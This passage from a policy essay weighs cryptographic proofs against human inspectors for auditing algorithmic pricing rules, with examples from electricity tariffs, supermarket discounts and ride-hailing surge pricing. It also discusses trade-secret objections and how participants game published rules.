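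The company could make this harder by including the forecasting model in the rule and using only raw sales records as inputs. It would then have to falsify the records. An independent party can also sign the inputs. This works well for batteries, because the tariff and California's emissions signal are public and a meter could sign its own readings. A supermarket's stock records are harder to verify, since staff may not know how much old food is on the shelf.

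A company's proofs could also all be valid even if it committed to a bad rule. The rule might give no weight to waste, or it might offer lower pay to drivers who have accepted low pay before. Everyone needs to see the same published list of fingerprints, because otherwise the company could use one rule for most customers and another for a few, with a valid proof for each. The proofs can't reveal prices the company set outside the system, so someone has to check that every price has a proof.

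### What an inspector can add

An inspector with the code, logs and change history could answer several questions that a proof cannot.

| Question | Cryptographic proof | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Did this price follow the committed rule? | Yes, for any price with a proof | Yes, for prices the inspector recalculates |
| What changed between versions? | Only what the company agrees to prove | The change itself, and often the reason for it |
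| Were the inputs true? | Only if someone independent vouches for them | Can compare them with sales records or meter readings |
| Is the rule a fair one? | No | Can read the rule and judge it |

The inspector can recalculate a random sample of prices rather than all of them. If 1% of prices break the rule, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the company could give the inspector edited logs or an old copy of the code. Published fingerprints would help, because the inspector could check that the files matched the ones the company had committed to at the time.

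Even the real code may not reveal the company's aims, as Castillo found with Uber's surge algorithm. The reasons Uber chose that rule over others may appear only in its records of the decision. Suppose a company tests two fare rules and adopts the more profitable one as long as average waits don't rise by more than ten seconds. Its objective is to maximise profit within a limit on waiting, although neither rule contains a term for profit. An inspector should therefore ask for the results of such tests and the criteria managers used to choose between versions.

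### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Newman (2024), in *Automated decision-making must be disclosed without revealing trade secrets*, reported that an adviser to the EU Court of Justice in the credit score case had said courts must balance the right to an explanation against the protection of such secrets. The Court later ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Platform Work Directive similarly lets national courts order the disclosure of confidential evidence while protecting it from wider release.

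This reply is convincing for confidential inspection but less so for publication. A rival who could read a supermarket's full rule would know when it was about to cut prices. If competing sellers could read one another's rules, they might find it easier to keep prices high without an agreement. But a company could publish only the weight it puts on waste, in pence per item, and keep its forecasting model private. Rivals would then learn how much the company is willing to pay to avoid wasting a loaf, but not how well it predicts who will buy one.

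The other objection is that people will exploit a rule once they know it. Linde did so when it raised its electricity use to inflate its baseline. Drivers who knew how many idle cars would trigger a surge could log off together until the fare rose. These are good reasons to keep some thresholds private, or to publish them only after they have changed, but weaker reasons to hide the weights. A shopper who learns that a shop values a saved loaf at 20p can do little with that except wait for the discount, which regular customers already do.

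Secrecy also keeps rules in use that should be replaced. If a company can profit by inflating its baseline, the operator could instead measure reductions against a randomly chosen comparison group, which a participant can't easily manipulate even if it knows the method. This works for thousands of similar thermostats, but it would not have worked for Linde because no comparable group of air separation plants existed. The grid operator would still have needed to inspect the plant's production schedule.
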